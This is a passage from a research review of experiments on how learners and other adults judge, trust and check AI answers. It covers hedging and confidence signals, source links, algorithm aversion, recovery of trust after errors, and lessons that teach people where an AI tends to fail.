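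The shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more often. Both results make sense if a short answer mainly makes its own reasoning easier to follow. Learners can tell from the answer itself that a conclusion doesn't follow from the previous line, and this is easier with fewer lines to read, but a shorter answer doesn't make a wrong date any easier to spot.

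An LLM's unprompted hedges can help identify its errors. Ahtisham and colleagues had four LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers said in maths lessons (as pressing a student for reasons, for instance) and briefly explain each label. They compared the labels with those of trained educators. Across 30,300 labels, explanations of wrong labels were five times more likely to use words like "might" and "could", while explanations of right ones had more words like "because". A simple program given only the explanations could identify most of the wrong labels.

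This is encouraging because it takes little computation, with no need to generate ten answers to every question. But the models were labelling transcripts, not teaching, and a program did the detecting. A student may not notice anything odd about a single "might". If a developer told the model to sound humble in every reply, the pattern would probably disappear.

### What readers infer from wording and length

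Even a good confidence score can't help readers who don't see it. In a UC Irvine release (2025), cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers describes a disconnect between "what LLMs know and what people think they know". In Steyvers and colleagues' *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read LLMs' answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. The researchers call the difference between the reader's confidence and the model's own the calibration gap. They call the difference in how well readers and models can tell right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap.

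Longer explanations made people more confident without being any more accurate. This is a concern for AI tutors, which tend to explain at length. Shorter explanations may even be more reliable. In Ahtisham and colleagues' data, they went with correct labels for most kinds of teacher talk. Students, like the adults, seem to mistake length for accuracy. When Wineburg and Ziv's group asked students in a pilot study to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources, one wrote approvingly that it "gave a detailed response".

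Steyvers and colleagues found that uncertain wording lowered readers' confidence, and then asked whether matching the wording to the model's confidence would close the gaps. They set two cut-offs for model confidence. Answers up to the lower cut-off should have a low-confidence explanation, those between the two a medium-confidence explanation, and those above the higher cut-off a high-confidence explanation. From the ratings they had already collected, they kept only those where the wording happened to match this rule. Both gaps were narrower in these ratings.

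The best-known evidence for matching a chatbot's wording to its confidence is a simulation, in which nobody used a chatbot that hedged this way. People who did might learn over time that the hedges reflected its confidence and pay more attention to them, which would make the real effect larger. They might equally get bored with the hedges. The simulation is good evidence that readers react to the words in the right direction, but weaker evidence about the effects of using such a tutor for a term.

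Small differences in wording can matter. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less and got more answers right, apparently because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. One reason might be that "it's not clear" can describe the subject as well as the answer. If a history tutor writes that it's not clear why a war broke out, a student may well conclude that historians disagree rather than that the tutor is unsure of its facts.

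People and models also attach different numbers to words of probability. USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) summarises work by Mayank Kejriwal, who found that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of 80%, while people read it as 65%. Suppose an AI tutor's 80% is accurate, and a student would get 70% of the same questions right alone. The student should prefer the tutor's answer, but would keep their own if they read "likely" as 65%.

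Steyvers and colleagues found the opposite error, in which readers trust an answer too much when it has no hedge. Because readers may trust an answer too little when it includes "likely", a designer who adds hedges to reduce overreliance could cause underreliance instead. Only a test with real students would show whether this happens.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on what to show with an answer. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no style questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, but participants weren't told this. Each answer appeared alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. Participants could open the links but not search the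 web.

The researchers made the questions hard on purpose, taking facts from children's books of oddities and keeping only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. That is why people who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is unusual for a quiz but familiar in a classroom, where the wrong answer is often the one that fits what students already believe.

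The sensitivity (d′) and the last two columns below are calculated from the experiment's percentages. The final column shows how many answers people would get right if they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d′ | Right overall | Right if AI were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
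| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. This difference between right and wrong answers was statistically significant (p = 0.002), though the increase for right answers alone was not. Of the signals in these experiments, links have the strongest evidence of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than only making them more cautious.

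The improvement was small, however. Even with links and no explanation, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. The best choice also depends on how accurate the AI is. In the experiment, links alone gave the most right answers. According to the last column, links alone would do worse than an explanation alone if the tutor were right 90% of the time, and the two would do equally well at about 75%. Showing both would work best with an accurate tutor, but people would accept more wrong answers than with links alone.

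Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. If the openers would otherwise have done as badly as the others, opening a link prevented only about one in six wrong answers. People who opened a link also took roughly a minute longer.

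Under the earlier checking rule, if absorbing an error wastes 20 minutes, a one-minute check that catches one error in six is worthwhile only when the tutor is wrong about 30% of the time or more. Participants chose whether to open links, and the true benefit would be even smaller if those who did were more careful in general, or larger if they opened links when they were most confused. The researchers found that the sources were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and a chatbot invented them, so a real tutor's links could easily be worse.

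Links made people more confident even in wrong answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence was 5.43 on a seven-point scale with links below the answer and 4.92 without them. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because it gave none. People seem to trust an answer partly because it has links, which is reasonable only if the tutor shows links more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

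Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes it roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The two groups contained different questions, which may account for part of the gap. The high agreement with the contradictory answers is more striking than the gap, since people could have caught an error like the one about Brazil with a simple division and no specialist knowledge.

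Before this experiment, the researchers had watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. The researchers then suggested follow-up requests, including asking ChatGPT how confident it was or why its answer might be wrong. People kept their answer in 44 of 47 tasks, and their confidence rose 19 times and fell 8 times. With so few people, this is only weak evidence, but it doesn't support relying on students to ask how uncertain the AI is.

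Reading a source sometimes helped people in those sessions catch a mistake. One person had to work out how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if each square holds twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The person believed the answer at first, then looked at the sources, spotted the mistake and got the problem right. The sources helped partly because the mistake was a single fact that the person could check on a web page.

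### What each signal asks of a novice

Suppose the tutor gives a student the wrong equation, 2x + 2y + 10 = 500, for the dog daycare problem, and the designer wants to signal doubt about that equation.

The tutor could write "I'm not sure this is right," which any student can read quickly. But the student has to guess how unsure the tutor is, and Kejriwal's result suggests that the guess will be inaccurate. The warning also doesn't show what is wrong, so a student who can't see the error won't know what to do about it.

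When a tutor shows "60% confident," students don't have to guess what a word for confidence means, but they have the harder task of working out what 60% means for a single equation that is either right or wrong, and whether 60% is low for this tutor. It is very low if most of the tutor's answers are marked 95%. A designer can do some of this interpretation for students with an instruction such as "Check this one before you go on," but then has to choose one threshold for everybody.

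Highlighting the "+ 10" would show the student where to look, which makes a check more likely to find the error. But it is hard to highlight the right part. Word probabilities also drop when there are several ways to phrase something, so a tutor could highlight a harmless choice of words and not the plus sign. Evidence on highlighting is limited and mixed. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which people saw the uncertain parts of a reply highlighted or read verbal hedges, and conclude that some kinds of uncertainty information help and others don't.

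A link to the textbook page on perimeters requires the most work from the student, who has to open it, find the relevant lines and apply a general rule to a yard with a gate in it. The page will be correct but won't mention gates. Students can use a link to check the height of a mountain or the meaning of a word in seconds, so links suit geography and biology facts better than algebra. In algebra, trying x = 100 and y = 145 in the equation is quicker than checking any source.

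For a novice, then, the most useful signal is probably one that points to a specific part of the answer and suggests a check the student can do, such as "Check the sign in front of the 10 by trying some numbers." None of these experiments tested a message like that on students. Its usefulness also depends on the tutor correctly identifying which part of its answer may be wrong.

### False alarms and unmarked errors

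Any warning label based on a confidence score will mark some right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, a student would see 36 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and would lose 39 right answers and 23 wrong ones. If the tutor showed those 62 answers with a warning label instead, most of the labels would be false alarms.

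This gets worse with more accurate tutors. In the ten-answer example, the low-confidence band contained three of the four wrong answers and two of the six right ones. Suppose better tutors had a signal with the same hit and false alarm rates.

| Tutor's accuracy | Labelled answers out of 100 | Labelled answers that are wrong | Unlabelled answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 60% | 20% |
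| 90% | 37 or 38 | 20% | 4% |
| 98% | 34 | 4% | 1% |

With the 98% tutor, a student who checked every labelled answer would find an error in about one in 23, assuming the checks never failed, and would be sensible to stop checking. Parasuraman and Riley's point about alarms applies more directly here than to a fixed notice, since designers who keep a threshold set for an older, weaker model will give students many needless warnings. Designers can raise the threshold so that fewer correct answers are labelled, but more errors will then go unlabelled too, unless the system also gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

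False alarms also reduce trust, because a student who sees a warning on every third answer may conclude that the tutor is no good. *User Perceptions of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* found that inconsistent replies threatened users' trust more than their immediate performance, and warns that people may abandon effective tools because of inconsistency. This is a reason not to show students the ten conflicting answers behind a low confidence score, even if showing them would be honest.

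The signal can also leave wrong answers unlabelled. In the middle row of the table, it misses a quarter of them, or two or three of every hundred answers the tutor gives. Students who have learned to look for labels will presumably check less carefully when there isn't one. This is reasonable on average, because unlabelled answers are more likely to be right than the tutor's answers as a whole. But the errors that remain are those to which the model assigned the highest confidence, and some will be common misconceptions that the student shares. Students might readily accept such errors, since Kim and colleagues' participants found wrong answers more believable than right ones before they were given any explanation.

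Some of a tutor's worst errors also contain no false statement to label as uncertain. When the Scratch tutor failed to address a child's mistake, it often said nothing false, and a reply such as "Great, what would you like to do next?" could receive a very high confidence score. To catch such an error, the tutor would need a separate estimate of how likely it was to have understood the child's work. A model that can't detect the mistake may give a high estimate there too.

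## Experiments on trust after people see an AI make mistakes

Companies and schools have a reason to keep quiet about an AI tutor's errors, since learners who hear about them may stop using it. Li and colleagues saw some learners turn away from a chatbot that hedged its answers. Most of the evidence on this risk comes from adults outside education, who watched a statistical model, a robot or a chatbot make mistakes and then decided how much to trust it.

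### Betting against a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play business school admissions officers and predict real students' percentile ranks among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice predictions and saw the true results, a second saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

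People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The same happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when people chose between the model's predictions and a stranger's.

People's estimates in the first study help to explain this. (The last row follows from the average bonuses.)

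| | Model's predictions within 5 percentiles | Own predictions within 5 percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by people who saw neither | 47% | 37% |
| Estimate by people who saw only the model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Estimate by people who saw both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual | 18% | 14% |

Everyone overestimated the model, but people who had seen only its results overestimated it least. Losing trust in the model therefore made their estimates of it more accurate. But they still greatly overestimated themselves, so they now thought the model was the worse choice. People who had seen both the model's results and their own rated the model slightly above themselves on average, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it.

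The effect wasn't always large. In an airline study with 1,036 people, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### A little control over the output

In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers had 288 people predict high school students' maths scores. They told everyone that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to take all of the model's predictions unchanged or none of them, 32% used it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% used it.

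The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In another study, 47% of people used the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 68% when they could move them by up to 2 percentiles and 71% when they could move them by up to 10.

Being able to adjust the model's predictions also helped after people had seen errors. Another 818 people made ten predictions using a method the researchers assigned, then learned how far off the predictions had been. Only those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident. In the next round, 12% of them chose to rely entirely on the model, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust its predictions.

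Students nearly always have this kind of control, because they can take one hint from a tutor and reject the next, so they should be less likely to abandon a tutor than the 2015 experiments suggest. But control didn't make participants good at finding errors. Their changes often made the model's predictions worse, and limiting the changes helped mainly by keeping their predictions close to the model's. A student who feels in control of a tutor may rely on it more, including when it is wrong.

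The follow-up is also relevant to the concern that telling people about an AI's errors will discourage them from using it. All the participants had read how inaccurate the model was, and about three quarters still used it when they could adjust its output.

### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite of algorithm aversion. They gave people identical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw another estimate. The weight of advice was 0.45 when the estimate was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. Advice labelled as algorithmic also had more influence when people predicted song rankings (0.37 compared with 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 compared with 0.26). The 119 researchers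 who tried to predict the result on romantic attraction expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of experiments are more consistent than their titles suggest. None of Logg and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm make an error. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who hadn't seen the model's results also tended to prefer it or have no preference.

People's trust in an algorithm also depends on whose judgement they would otherwise use. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past results, and 88% of people chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. People seem to start out fairly willing to trust an algorithm, but less so when the alternative is their own judgement, and even less after they see it make mistakes. This last drop doesn't always happen, though. Logg and colleagues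 cite a study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err.

We might expect able students to give up on a tutor sooner than beginners after an error, because a student who can't start a problem has no answer of their own to prefer. Logg and colleagues' last experiment is consistent with this. They compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

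Students also have to notice an error before it can lower their trust. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result after every practice prediction, but learners using Li and colleagues' statistics chatbot reported only about 15% of its errors. Many learners may keep trusting a tutor because they don't notice its mistakes.

### Easy mistakes and hard ones

LLMs can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard, which researchers call the jagged frontier. An AI tutor might explain integration well and then make a subtraction error, and a student who notices could reasonably wonder what else is wrong.

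*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's reliance on an AI tool depends on how difficult the tasks it fails are. The study showed 577 American adults the tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and these were either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, for which they would write the instructions themselves and win 50 cents each time it succeeded. The auction's rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

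The second column below shows the tool's value if it kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, and the last column shows the success rate at which the average bid would break even.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Value of using the tool | Average bid | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents | 42% |

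People used the tool less when it made more errors, as Anthis and colleagues expected. But between the first row and the last, the tool's value fell by 20 cents and bids fell by only 6 cents. People underreacted to the errors, and they undervalued the most accurate tool the most. Some may have disliked risking money or doubted that they could write good instructions, which would explain the low bids and part of why they changed so little. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so it was reasonable for people to give some weight to their earlier experience with AI.

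Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.16). There were hints of an effect in other results. People's general expectations of AI fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but this comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis.

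A tutor that fails on simple arithmetic may therefore lose no more trust than one that fails on a hard proof, if students notice either kind of error. But students mostly notice the simple ones. Suppose a tutor makes two arithmetic slips and eight conceptual errors in every 100 answers, and a student notices 90% of the slips but only 15% of the conceptual errors. The student notices about three errors, and nearly two of them are slips. If the developer then fixes the arithmetic, the student notices about one error in 100 answers, although eight remain. The student's trust could rise much faster than the tutor's accuracy, because the slips were the student's main evidence that the tutor could be wrong.

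### How far trust should fall

A fall in trust is justified if it brings the learner's belief closer to the tutor's real accuracy. Suppose a student starts out expecting the tutor to be right 95% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if the tutor had already answered 19 of 20 questions correctly. The tutor then gets 8 of the next 10 right. By Bayes' rule, the student's new estimate should be

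(19 + 8) ÷ (20 + 10) = 90%

If the student would get only half of the questions right alone, the tutor is still a much better source of answers. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile when the tutor was wrong more than 10% of the time, so this student is now on the borderline. After seeing two errors, the student should consider checking more, but giving up the tutor altogether would be an overreaction, at least if the aim is to get answers right.

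By this standard, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants overreacted, because they abandoned a model that still outperformed them. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports a similar reaction on a smaller scale. When people followed an AI's advice and it turned out worse than their own judgement, they trusted the AI less on the next task and did worse on it. One bad answer is weak evidence about the next, so the drop in trust was probably too large. This analysis was exploratory, however, and over the whole experiment people trusted the AI more as they saw that it was usually accurate.

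Students who trust an AI less also don't necessarily use it less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students compared explanations from people and from AI. They trusted the AI less but relied on it more, mainly because it was always available and they could ask it questions anonymously. The sample is too small to be more than weak evidence, but it suggests that students who rate a tutor lower after an error may still keep using it.

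### Early errors and late ones

If a tutor's accuracy is stable, the order of its errors shouldn't affect what a learner finally believes. Two errors in 30 answers are the same evidence whether they come first or last. But a learner who leaves after an early error never sees the later correct answers. A tutor that is right 90% of the time has a 27% chance of making at least one error in its first three answers. If every student who saw such an error left, more than a quarter of the class would stop using a tutor that is usually right.

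There is little direct evidence on whether early errors affect trust differently from late ones. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) notes that few researchers had studied this, and cites earlier work by the same group in which good and bad first impressions affected how much people relied on a system. Anthis and colleagues could test it with their published data, because half of their participants saw the diagrams from easiest to hardest and half in reverse, so the errors came early for some and late for others.

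Studies of other machines suggest that early reliability gives trust limited protection against later errors. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, people judged signals that an automated vehicle displays to pedestrians. Their average trust rose from 4.75 to 5.32 while the signals were reliable, then fell below its starting level to 4.04 after malfunctions. Everyone saw the reliable signals first, so the study can't show whether early malfunctions would have reduced trust more.

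Trust can also recover when the AI later succeeds. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and had them bet on either the robot or a coin toss. The robot's perceived reliability recovered when it succeeded after a failure, without any apology or explanation. But participants had to watch the later videos, whereas a student can stop using a tutor after it makes a mistake.

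People are probably less willing to forgive repeated errors than a single one. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of people would give a construction robot another task after one failure, but only 63% would after two. Some of that drop is justified, because two errors in a row are stronger evidence that the robot is unreliable.

### Admitting, correcting and explaining an error

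In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 adults chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made one false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or another chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. People's beliefs changed by about the same amount in all three groups. But they rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.76 when the web page did and 4.79 when Dr. Kerry did.

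Sen and Lee's experiment shows that a chatbot keeps more trust by correcting itself than by leaving the correction to another source. It doesn't quite show their conclusion that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility, because nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the error and Drew made a mistake in every group.

Drew's friendliness also aroused suspicion in some cases. One person who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". Some students might react similarly if a teacher corrected a cheerful AI tutor in front of the class. That isn't necessarily bad, since the class would learn the right answer and that the tutor can be wrong.

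Explanations also seem to help restore trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people's trust in a robot fell sharply after a breach, then recovered to an average of 7.89 if the robot gave an explanation and 6.21 if it didn't. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) asked 162 people to choose between chatbot apologies in written scenarios. People generally preferred apologies that explained how the error had come about, but they had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented a reference, the error most like a tutor's hallucination. The study didn't measure whether people would use the chatbot again.

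Learners may judge an AI tutor's errors differently from a person's. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, one student blamed an AI's marking mistake on the limits of its memory, while another put a marking mistake down to ordinary human fallibility. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. A tutor that visibly corrects itself might weaken that belief, although it may repeat the mistake in its next conversation.

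Restoring trust isn't always good, though. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes earlier research in which explaining why a system might err prevented distrust from growing, but also increased unwarranted reliance. Automatic apologies are as uninformative as hedges on every answer. If a student wrongly objects to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 and the tutor apologises anyway, the student may still trust the tutor but come away without the correct answer.

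### Does a warning soften the blow?

In theory, a warning should protect trust when the tutor makes its first error, but no experiment seems to have tested this with learners. The Tokyo trial comes close because it randomly assigned a warning about its tutor, a cartoon fox, but the fox never made a mistake.

The closest evidence comes from driving. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on in-car automation, examined how drivers' initial ideas about a system affected their trust in it. A description that left out potential problems raised trust and acceptance at first, but both steadily declined when drivers ran into limitations they hadn't expected. If learners respond the same way, a company that doesn't mention errors will gain trust only until learners start to notice them. That could take much longer with a tutor than with a car, because drivers can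 usually tell when a car isn't doing what it should.

*The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) also cites research in which explaining how an automated system behaves prevented trust from falling after a malfunction. This suggests that a warning should describe how the tutor fails. A general warning may add little to what people already expect. In a survey of AI users, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), most respondents knew that AI makes mistakes, and they disliked vague, repeated reminders. They preferred wording that told them what to do, such as double-checking for accuracy.

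Even telling people a model's precise average error beforehand doesn't fully protect their trust in it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants who had read this figure but had to use the model's predictions unchanged still lost confidence in the model. They might have lost more without the figure, but every group in the study received it.

Researchers who test a warning with learners will need to measure where trust ends up as well as how far it falls. The student who expected 95% accuracy dropped to 90% after two errors in ten answers. A warned student who started at 90%, and held that expectation just as firmly, would drop to (18 + 8) ÷ 30, or about 87%, after the same errors. The warned student's trust falls less but ends up lower, so a study that reported only the fall would overstate the warning's benefit.

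A better trial would give half of the students a specific warning, have the tutor make an obvious error with half of the warned students and half of the unwarned ones, and then count how many of the tutor's later correct answers students accept. If the warning limits the loss of trust, the error should reduce that number less among the warned students. The researchers would also have to count the wrong answers that students accept after the error, because a warning that makes errors seem normal could lead students to take them less seriously.

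## Experiments on teaching learners where AI fails and making them check

Students who know that a tutor makes mistakes still have to find them. Designers can help by describing the kinds of questions the tutor tends to get wrong, or by changing the task so that students think or check before they accept an answer. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on adults.

### Describing an AI's weak spots

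Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested a simple way of teaching people where an AI fails. They had 225 people spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and others saw the answers and, for items in two groups that the AI handled badly, a sentence about its accuracy. Each person judged 30 items. The AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary items right, but only 3 of the 10 in those two groups.

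The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, and the description removed that disadvantage. Overall, people who had both the AI's answers and the descriptions did better than people working alone on the review and bird tasks. They didn't do significantly better on any task than people who saw only the AI's answers, though with about 25 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

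The descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy on either group of reviews where the AI was weak, although they should have been easy to use. A review is either real or fake, so someone who reads that the AI is 20% accurate on this type can get 80% right by always choosing the opposite. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI, even when they knew it was probably wrong.

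They also think that naming the weak groups led people to rely on the AI more for everything else, although people's trust ratings didn't change. Students warned that an AI tutor makes mistakes in geometry might likewise assume it is reliable in algebra.

### From errors to lessons

Cabrera and colleagues chose the weak groups themselves, but the developer of a real tutor has to find them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the search in three steps.

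1. Find the groups. The developer collects questions with known answers and records how well the AI and people do on each. Software turns every question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which puts similar questions close together. It then looks for clusters where people would do better if they used the AI more, or less, than they do now.
2. Describe them. An LLM reads examples from inside and outside a cluster and writes a description of what sets the cluster apart. The software looks for examples that don't fit the description, and the LLM revises it. In one case, a description of highways at night became one of clear, uncongested highways at night.
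3. Teach them. The learner tries an example from the cluster and finds out whether the AI was right. The learner then reads the description, sees how accurate people and the AI are on such examples, and gets advice on whether to use the AI's answer.

The lessons seemed to help people spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. Accuracy was 77.2% without the lessons and 82.6% with them. However, a group that practised on examples with feedback but saw no descriptions reached 80.4%. With 50 people per group, the difference between 80.4% and 82.6% could be due to chance, so practice may explain much of the gain.

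The lessons didn't help when GPT-3.5 answered multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. People scored 75.0% without them and 74.4% with them. Both groups had already seen a card with basic facts about the AI, including its average accuracy, so the experiment tested whether lessons add anything to a simpler disclosure.

### Why the lessons seemed to fail with an LLM

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of that null result. The LLM's errors might have been too scattered to teach, the software might have described them badly, or the researchers might have measured the wrong outcome.

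To judge whether a group of errors is worth teaching, they use two measures:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the AI's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a statistics tutor gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and 6 of those errors are among its 15 answers on conditional probability. That topic has a coverage of 60% (6 of the 10 errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (6 wrong answers to 9 right ones). A vague group such as "difficult questions" might have high coverage but a low error ratio, because the tutor gets most of them right. Stringham and colleagues treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the AI was wrong at least a third of the time.

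GPT-3.5 did have such groups. On a set of school maths problems it had five, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. The descriptions were more likely to be the problem. The researchers scored how well automatically written descriptions matched the known weak topics, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged above 3.25. Giving an LLM all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages as high as 4.47.

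Mozannar and colleagues' outcome measure was also a problem. It counted how many questions people got right with the AI's help, but someone can know that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. Stringham and colleagues propose measuring error predictability, which is how often a person correctly anticipates whether the AI is likely to fail. People say whether they would use the AI for each question, would not use it, or are uncertain, and they don't have to answer the question themselves.

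Twenty people, recruited from doctoral students in language technology and their friends, took this test before and after lessons based on Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions. Eighteen improved. The results varied widely by subject.

| Subject | Correct predictions before lessons | Correct predictions after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
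| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Questions that fit no lesson | 0% | 63% |

The last row suggests that the overall improvement is partly an artefact. The right response to a question that fitted no lesson was "uncertain", which people had little reason to choose before they knew what the lessons covered. Five of the 20 questions seem to have been of this kind. If the overall score includes them, they added about 16 percentage points to it, while the average overall gain was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 for those with it. The study also had no control group that took the test twice without lessons.

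People improved on nearly all the subjects the lessons named. Where they got worse, they had probably applied a lesson too widely. One lesson taught them that the LLM does well on sociology questions, and they seem to have extended this to moral dilemmas, where it did badly. Another taught them to avoid it for math questions that involve calculations, which may have made them distrust it on statistics. A lesson that improves discrimination in one topic can therefore cause overreliance or underreliance in a related one.

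A correct lesson about where an AI tutor fails can still lead a student to avoid the tutor when checking its answers would be better. Stringham and colleagues give the example of a guideline not to use the LLM for linear equations in one variable. Following a guideline like this can lose correct answers. The statistics tutor in this report's example gets 9 of its 15 conditional probability questions right, so a student who would get half of them right alone would lose one or two correct answers by avoiding it on that topic.

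### When the developer updates the model

Lessons about a model's errors go out of date when the model changes. On the same maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five groups worth teaching and GPT-4o had one, so at least four of the five lessons would no longer be worth teaching to someone who switched to GPT-4o. If an update to the statistics tutor left only one error in the 15 conditional probability questions, a student who still avoided the tutor on those questions would get seven or eight right, instead of the 14 they would get by relying on it.

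Updates can also create new weak spots. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews with developers who fixed one problem and then saw the model fail in unrelated ways. They suggest testing each new version and giving users new descriptions with it. A company that controls its tutor can do this, but it is harder for a teacher whose class uses a general chatbot, because the provider may change the model at any time.

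There is also less to teach learners about better models. GPT-4o's one weak group contained only 11.2% of its errors, so someone who perfectly learned a lesson about that group would still have no warning about the other 89%. A developer could lower the error ratio needed for a lesson, but students would then have more lessons to remember and more false alarms. Lessons about how a tutor responds to students may stay accurate for longer than lessons about topics, since several LLMs have rejected correct work in an unexpected form.

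### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

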